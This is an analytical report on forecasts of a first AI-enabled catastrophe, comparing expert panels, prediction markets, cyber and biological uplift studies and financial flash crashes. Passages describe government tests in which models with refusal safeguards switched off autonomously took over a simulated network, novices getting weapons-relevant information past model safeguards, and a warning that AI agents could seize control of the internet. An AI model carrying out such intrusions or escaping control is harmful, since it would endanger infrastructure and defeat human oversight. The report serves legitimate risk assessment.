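# Forecasts of the first major AI-enabled catastrophe and the response to it

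## What forecasters expect the first AI catastrophe to be

An AI-enabled catastrophe is a single event that causes mass deaths or very large economic damage and that would not have happened, or not on that scale, without artificial intelligence. People who study the subject usually have in mind one of a few events: a cyberattack on power grids or hospitals, an engineered epidemic, a financial crash, an accident with automated weapons, or the failure of a system that many others depend on. They disagree about which will come first and how governments would respond. Since 2022 several groups have tried to estimate the probabilities, using expert panels, forecasting tournaments and betting markets.

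Forecasters' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from 0.01% to 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Some forecasts set the threshold at fifty deaths, about as many as in the crash of a regional airliner, and others set it at a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The estimates also depend on whether a forecast covers misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm on purpose, or malfunction, in which an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way its operators did not intend. A forecast limited to malfunction excludes attacks by hackers and terrorists. The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast question ends as yes or no, specify both the threshold and the cause, but people usually leave them out when they quote the percentage.

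### The LEAP panel in mid-2026

The fullest recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. The institute plans to run the survey for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the survey's launch paper, describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also polls members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

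In the ninth wave of its survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance of it by 2031 and even odds by 2035.

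Multiplying the two answers gives the chance of a catastrophe by a given year. For the experts, that is 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155 (roughly 15%) by 2031 and 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31 (31%) by 2035. The superforecasters' figures are slightly higher, at about 17% and 35%.

These products are rough, because the median of a set of products is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists give the event a 20%, 60% and 90% chance of happening, and put a half, a tenth and a quarter of that chance, respectively, before 2031. Their own figures for 2031 are then 10%, 6% and 22.5%, with a median of 10%, whereas multiplying the medians of 60% and a quarter gives 15%. The panel's real figure could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than the simple product. The median of 62% also leaves out how much the experts disagree. In the launch survey, disagreement between experts made up about half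 of the total spread in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure (such as power, water, hospitals, communications and payments) or a cyberattack. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate human weaponization of AI. This ranking is for a threshold of 50 deaths. It would probably be different at a million, since a botched software change in a hospital network can kill dozens of people but has no obvious way to kill a million. The low threshold is the right one for forecasting the first catastrophe, though, because small catastrophes are likely to happen before large ones.

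In the same wave, experts also forecast large harms that would not come from a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. A year of fraud could therefore cost nearly as much as the catastrophe in the panel's question, even if no single theft came close. If progress is rapid, the median expert also sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

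### Markets and open forecasting sites

Manifold users bet play money on questions that other users write. One question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, counts each death as $10 million in losses, so an incident that kills 100 people is enough for a yes. On 30 October 2025, the market gave a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030.

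The market counts a disaster if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the person does the planning and uses the AI as a research assistant. A terrorist attack using an ordinary bomb built with a chatbot's help would not count, but one using a new kind of bomb that the chatbot invented would. Temporary stock market crashes do not count. One user asked whether the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company stopped computers around the world, would have counted if a chatbot had written the bug. The market's creator was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. By that standard, many of the infrastructure errors at the top of LEAP's list would not count.

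Trading is also very thin. The Manifold market had 70 traders in July 2025 and 71 in October. Between those months, its probability for 2026 fell from 34% to 25%, while its probability for 2030 stayed at 71%. A more recent Manifold market, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, gave a 25% chance on 9 May 2026 of an incident costing over $100 million during 2026. It had 26 traders, and an AI had written its description. Another Manifold question, on a thousand deaths by the end of 2035, can resolve yes on a "clearly linked chain of incidents" instead of a single event, which makes a yes much easier to reach.

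Metaculus pools its users' forecasts without betting, and some of its questions have already resolved. In May 2023, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters ended at about 1%, and the question resolved no in January 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), a looser question about attacks in which language models play an important part, also resolved no. Both crowds were right, but this is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 10% would have looked nearly as good and saying no gets easier as the deadline approaches.

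The forecasts on the open questions are harder to take at face value. In November 2025, Metaculus listed two such questions beside the one by dschwarz and will_aldred. Users gave an 80% chance that before 2032 an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage, and a 40% chance that one would kill at least 1,000 or do $200 billion of damage. These figures imply that if the smaller disaster happens, there is a 50% chance that one ten times as deadly or two hundred times as costly also happens before 2032.

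The 40% is also inconsistent with LEAP's forecast. Any malfunction that killed 1,000 people or cost $200 billion would meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, and LEAP also includes misuse, so its event should be at least as likely. Yet the LEAP experts' answers imply only about 15% by 2031. Differences in wording and a few months' difference in deadline do not explain so large a gap. The most likely explanation is that different people chose to answer, and that worried people are more drawn to questions about disasters. The Metaculus figures and the price of the $1 billion market are also at least half a year older than LEAP's. LEAP deserves more weight than either site on this question because it fixed its panel in advance and gave everyone the same wording.

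### The 2022 tournament and a tenth of humanity

Before LEAP, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which dealt with far larger disasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast the chance of human extinction and of catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They first answered alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later stages brought the two groups together. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

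Forecasts for dates after 2030 would take too long to check, so the institute asked each participant to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say and rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 30 AI experts gave a median probability of 12% to an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, while 88 superforecasters gave 2.13%. In 2026, LEAP asked its experts a similar question under a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

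| Chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. People who were good at predicting others' answers tended to see less risk, which gives the sceptics some support. The five AI experts who did this best had a median forecast of only 3% by 2100. But the superforecasters scored highest because they were good at predicting one another's answers. They are a fairly small social circle and had talked about forecasts for years, so the result may reflect acquaintance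 more than insight.

The two camps disagreed mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any workable way to kill so many people. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. The other side replied that there are many possible means, from engineered pathogens to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

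Hardly any of this applies to an event with 50 deaths, which requires neither a superhuman machine nor a way of reaching remote villages. Human defences that usually work can still fail once. That probably explains why the two groups' 2026 forecasts were so close, at 62% and 70%, with the superforecasters more pessimistic this time. These forecasts don't show whether the groups' old disagreement about the larger catastrophe has narrowed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, an earlier follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found the same pattern. It brought together sceptics and worried experts who differed by about 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe, and discussion narrowed that gap by about one point. On a much broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, their medians were 30% and 40%.

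Forecasters disagree widely about disasters between the two thresholds. In October 2024, six members of Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, gave probabilities from 1% to 40% for an AI disaster that kills about a million people within ten years. Some LEAP panellists doubted that a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. They expected a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI event short of the worst case, to lead to protective rules first.

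### Why the MIT study's figures look so high

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of a project based at MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The panel rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds between September and November 2025, and put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of them. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

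In this study, catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths. So the experts seem to give a 21% chance of harm on that scale by 2030, while LEAP's experts give about a 15% chance of a disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2031. On the study's scale, a disaster with 50 deaths would be "substantial", two levels below catastrophic.

The other outcomes that count as catastrophic mostly explain the puzzle. They include more than $100 billion in financial loss and a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated the harm from each kind of risk over five years, so many small frauds could add up to $100 billion without any single large event. The researchers had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* omitted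 this point when it reported a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", although an expert could have given 21% while thinking only of financial loss.

The panel was also different. Its members were AI risk specialists with no forecasting record to check. Some had put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists may be unusually worried. They also report means, whereas LEAP reports medians. A few respondents who answer 80% will raise a mean but leave a median unchanged.

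For the headline figures, the experts had to assume business as usual, with no AI-specific safeguards beyond those already in place. When they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards instead, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. LEAP's experts had no such instruction for the 50-death question and could allow for whatever safeguards they expected. The 18 figures also can't be added together, because the same disaster could fall into several categories. The study is a reasonable guide to which risks specialists rank highest, but a poor one to when the first catastrophe will happen.

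### The case against asking

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, think such forecasts misdirect policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they described what they took to be the median outcome and declined to put probabilities on it. In a later commentary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn institutions against "the false comfort of prediction" and tell them to prepare for effects nobody can foresee.

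In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI raises the risk of misuse, and they expect under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be in real danger. But they argue that holding back a powerful model helps for a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the maker's control, soon catch up. They think money is better spent on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies patched faster, tested their software automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. The equivalent for biology is screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous supplies. These measures work whether or not AI played a part in the attack, and work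 on them can start without a forecast of the first catastrophe.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can assign probabilities only to disasters somebody has thought of, and that many of the risks from advanced AI may be ones nobody has thought of. LEAP's ranking of causes is therefore limited to those its panellists could already imagine.

AI ethics researchers object on different grounds. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development by arguing that talk of hypothetical disasters draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. The complaint has since spread to the trade press, where PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article about the MIT study, criticises a debate "fixating on science-fiction scenarios" while slower harms accumulate.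 Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, offers some support for the argument by reporting a surge in recorded incidents of harm from AI, which suggests that current prevention is falling short.

This objection is a strong one against the idea of a *first catastrophe*, because a definition that requires a single event excludes slow harm, however large. The MIT panel, which was not limited to single events, put the risks from inequality and unemployment and from environmental harm above 10% even with pragmatic safeguards.

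Forecasters defend their predictions partly by being willing to have them scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 2022 tournament's forecasts on the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on these questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's view of catastrophe. Forecasts of AI progress have been weaker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both superforecasters and machine learning researchers underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low. If forecasters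 continue to underestimate AI progress, forecasts that depend on how soon AI becomes capable will tend to place the danger too late.

A second reply is that forecasts can guide spending even when people disagree about the numbers. The superforecasters of 2022 thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, they gave AI the largest share. The two sides also disagree less than it seems about where the money should go, because the infrastructure errors and cyberattacks that LEAP's panellists put first threaten the same hospitals and power grids that Kapoor and Narayanan want to defend. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly with the team behind the far more alarming "AI 2027" scenario, predicted that AI would remain unfit for settings that demand high reliability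 until at least 2029. If that is right, operators who install it in such settings before then risk the kind of accident that LEAP's forecasters expect.

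## Cyberattacks and biological weapons as the first catastrophe

LEAP's forecasters put cyberattacks near the top of their list of likely causes and deliberate weaponization of AI further down. Cyberattacks and biological attacks both require several steps. To black out a country, an attacker has to break into many utilities' networks, gain control of physical equipment and keep the power off while engineers try to restore it. To start an epidemic, an attacker has to know which virus to make, succeed in making it and avoid arrest, and the virus then has to spread.

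Researchers define uplift as how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as web search. A large uplift at one step adds little risk if nearly everyone still fails at the next.

### What models can do inside a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the hardest of these networks, called Zero Energy, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, Claude Mythos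 Preview had become the first model to finish a much easier AISI network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had deliberately left a way into that network but not into Zero Energy, where the models had to find their own.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse much hacking work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security staff monitoring it, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy imitated a research company's office network, so taking it over does not show that a model could operate the machinery of a power station or a water plant.

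In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested two models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

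### What attackers are doing

Most attackers use weaker tools. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software works fast, searches exhaustively and costs little to run, but it is noisy and so, for now, easy to detect. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

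Three weeks earlier, British officials had reported no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Both statements can be true, because hackers may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Technology outages had also disrupted services across the US in the preceding weeks, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments*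 (ThreatRoundup, 2026), and the FBI gave no count of incidents. The warnings show that attackers are trying, but they don't help much in estimating how often an attempt could turn into a disaster.

The NCSC judges that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

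### From a break-in to $100 billion of damage

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an attacker would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage through the grid. LEAP uses the same financial threshold. Such an outage amounts to 700 million person-days without power, at a cost of about $140 each. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, which would come to about 70,000 person-days, the equivalent of 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

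GovAI examined two ways of causing a blackout this large: damaging critical equipment, and setting off a cascade of failures and sustaining it. It found no single technical obstacle that a better model could remove. The main constraint is organisational, since the attackers would have to combine many skills and coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but outside a war the prospect of retaliation gives them a strong reason not to.

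The Astra results weaken this argument somewhat. If an AI agent can work through a company network for $168, a small group could run a hundred of them for about $17,000. Such agents could supply much of the labour that a large operation needs. They would still need expertise in specialised grid equipment and the ability to stay hidden in monitored networks, and AISI tested neither.

GovAI thinks a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one. At the same cost per person, it would leave ten million people without power for a week. That would fall far short of LEAP's financial threshold, but in winter it could easily kill 50 people. The smaller blackout is therefore more important than the $100 billion one for the question of which catastrophe comes first.

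A computer worm avoids the problem of coordination because it copies itself between machines without anyone having to select the victims. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that the WannaCry worm of 2017 did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya, a few weeks later, about $10 billion. Both could have been much worse, since WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have done around $100 billion of damage.

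The hard part of making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that needs no action from the user and gives the attacker extensive control. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked several that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya had both used them. Plenty of people are also willing to release worms. Individual hackers did so regularly between 1998 and 2005, until better security made it too difficult for most of them.

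Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked a small group of security experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that the AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards. Their median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, compared with a world in which AI stopped improving. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so these figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

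The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because models became much better at developing exploits in 2026. When they wrote, they did not think AI had reached this level, since nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it. Exploit development, the step that kept worms rare, is therefore the one AI is making easier fastest, and much of the risk now depends on who can get unrestricted access to the strongest models.

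### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, points out in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that large software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Linux's maintainers, whose software runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. A software company also has to find a flaw only once to protect every customer who installs the update. These advantages are the best reason to doubt that better hacking models must lead to more disasters, and they support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that governments should spend on resilience.

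Publishing a fix does not ensure that people install it. The WannaCry worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for two months earlier, but many computers still lacked the fix. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will favour attackers for now because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that giving vetted defenders a four-month head start with a new model would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months was long enough.

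The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. It came out in February, before Mythos and Astra. The answer probably depends on the target. Faster repairs should help most with modern software that updates itself, which a worm would have to infect to spread widely. They would help a water company much less if its equipment is twenty years old and hard to take offline.

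### From a test score to an epidemic

The most detailed forecasts for biology come from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If those yearly rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

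Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025.

The 1.5% risk forecast does not necessarily apply now that a chatbot has passed the test in 2025. People who expected this milestone in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving along with much more capable AI in general. On the other hand, experts who were wrong by five years about the test could also be too slow to anticipate what comes next.

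Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. Righetti multiplies the number of people who could make a virus and escape detection by the share who would try in a given year, and then by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which is put at about one in five. Righetti then supposes that AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesise influenza and also helps with planning. The number of people who could do this rises from about 89,000 to nearly a million, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Since about one in five attacks would cause an epidemic, these figures imply a serious attack roughly every 20 years, instead of every 130 years or so.

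The risk rises less than the number of people capable of an attack because Righetti assumes that a typical graduate is less likely to attempt one than someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Such assumptions about motive are based on very few cases, and the 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a similar median estimate of 0.6%.

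### What happened when novices tried

Researchers can test whether AI really does help so many more people. In a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran at the nonprofit Active Site between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on molecular biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full set of core tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from scratch, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

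Each group had about 77 people, so those percentages correspond to four people and five. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. This is compatible with a modest benefit, but it is evidence against an uplift as large as the ten points in Righetti's scenario, at least for those models and for people with so little experience.

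Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a more worrying pattern, with the AI group doing better at 16 of 17 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people attempted all the steps, but it suggests that AI helped with parts of the work.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the trial with another published the same month, in which novices answered biology questions at a computer and did substantially better with AI. About nine in ten also reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for weapons, despite the models' safeguards. The two studies suggest that AI has helped people acquire knowledge much more than it has helped them do the work by hand. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher help run the Active Site trial, notes that o3 had already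 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties before the trial began.

Sceptics would expect this gap. Some biosecurity experts regard AI-enabled bioterrorism as speculative, and Righetti acknowledges that biological attacks have been very rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks still failed. People who are more worried can reasonably reply that the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and that novices may be the wrong people to test, because a trained biologist who lacks one or two pieces of knowledge is closer to success than a beginner.

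The Forecasting Research Institute has also revisited the question since the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results, then reconsider the risk after learning the results. The forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% predate this evidence.

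The forecast risk depends heavily on safeguards. In the institute's 2025 study, the experts also put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Of these measures, only screening would still work if a comparable open-weight model appeared. The International AI Safety Report records that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

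### Predictions from company leaders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that in two to three years AI might be able to fill in the missing steps of a large-scale biological attack, which would enable many more people to carry one out. That period ended in July 2026 without any publicly known attack of this kind. His forecast was about what AI could do, though, so the absence of an attack does not show that it was wrong. The Active Site trial, a year before the period ended, found no clear sign that AI gave novices this ability.

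*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Associated Press, 2026) reports another warning from Amodei, made in September 2026, that without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could become able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. That deadline falls between March and September 2027. The warning was about AI escaping human control, so a deliberate attack would not confirm it.

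Critics of such warnings point out that calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and that strict rules can be harder on smaller competitors. Amodei's defenders can answer that his September warning came with a call for the industry to slow down, which would cost Anthropic money. These motives don't settle whether the warning is true, so outside tests are more useful. AISI's work on Zero Energy supports OpenAI's high rating of its own models' hacking ability. No such test supports a date for the first disaster, and chief executives lack the scored forecasting records that would give their dates much weight.

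### Which would come first

An epidemic would probably be far worse than a cyberattack. Righetti worked on both GovAI models, so their estimates can be roughly compared. The increase in biological risk is about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at around $100 billion. Wider access to elite exploits adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. The biological figure is ten to a hundred times as large, even though it comes from an event with only a 1% chance in any year.

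A cyberattack is nonetheless much more likely to come first. Attackers are already using AI against infrastructure, and if an attempt fails they can easily try again the same day. A would-be bioterrorist needs weeks or months of laboratory work, during which suppliers or the police might notice. Once an attack has begun, a worm can do most of its damage within hours, while an epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, which leaves some time to contain it. The first attack of either kind to reach LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths will most likely be a hack of a hospital or utility through a flaw that its owner knew about but had not fixed.

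## Accidents in finance, war and infrastructure

AI can cause a catastrophe without an attacker if a system does the wrong thing quickly, in many places at once or where other systems depend on it. LEAP's panellists ranked cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into infrastructure as the most likely sources of the first catastrophe, followed by military systems.

When systems act quickly, an error can do its damage before people notice and correct it. Close links between systems can also leave people too little time to intervene. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems "tightly coupled" when a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

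The risk from banks using similar AI models is harder to see. Suppose ten banks use ten different models, each with a 1% chance on a given day of misreading the market and selling everything. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If the banks share one model and feed it the same data, the chance is close to 1%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a regulator who inspected the banks one at a time would find no difference.

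### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. A joint inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold positions very briefly, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell 3% in four minutes. Shortly afterwards, it fell another 1.7% in 14 seconds, during which the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

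An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to return, and the price began to recover.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which kept falling on other exchanges. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, too little to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. Nearly $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, but lasting losses were far smaller, so even a crash of this size would not be a catastrophe by most definitions.

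Regulators afterwards introduced price limits on individual shares. On 24 August 2015 these limits triggered more than 1,200 trading halts, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares were not trading. Circuit breakers based on prices also give a firm little protection against losses caused by its own software. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its engineers had missed one of eight servers when they installed new code, and the old code on that server sent out millions of unwanted orders.

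### What financial regulators fear from AI

Neither case involved modern AI. The Bank of England worries that AI agents could reproduce the 2010 pattern across more of the financial system. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank's November warning that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. This could happen even if every agent worked as its owner intended. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports a further warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents might collude or make it harder for others to find a buyer.

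For now, few firms give agents that much freedom. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that trading firms were using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance. AI may also make markets steadier. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) listed better risk management and deeper liquidity among AI's possible benefits. A crash caused by similar trading agents would count as an AI-enabled catastrophe if the losses were large and lasting, but it is unlikely to be the first one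 because the market has so few autonomous agents.

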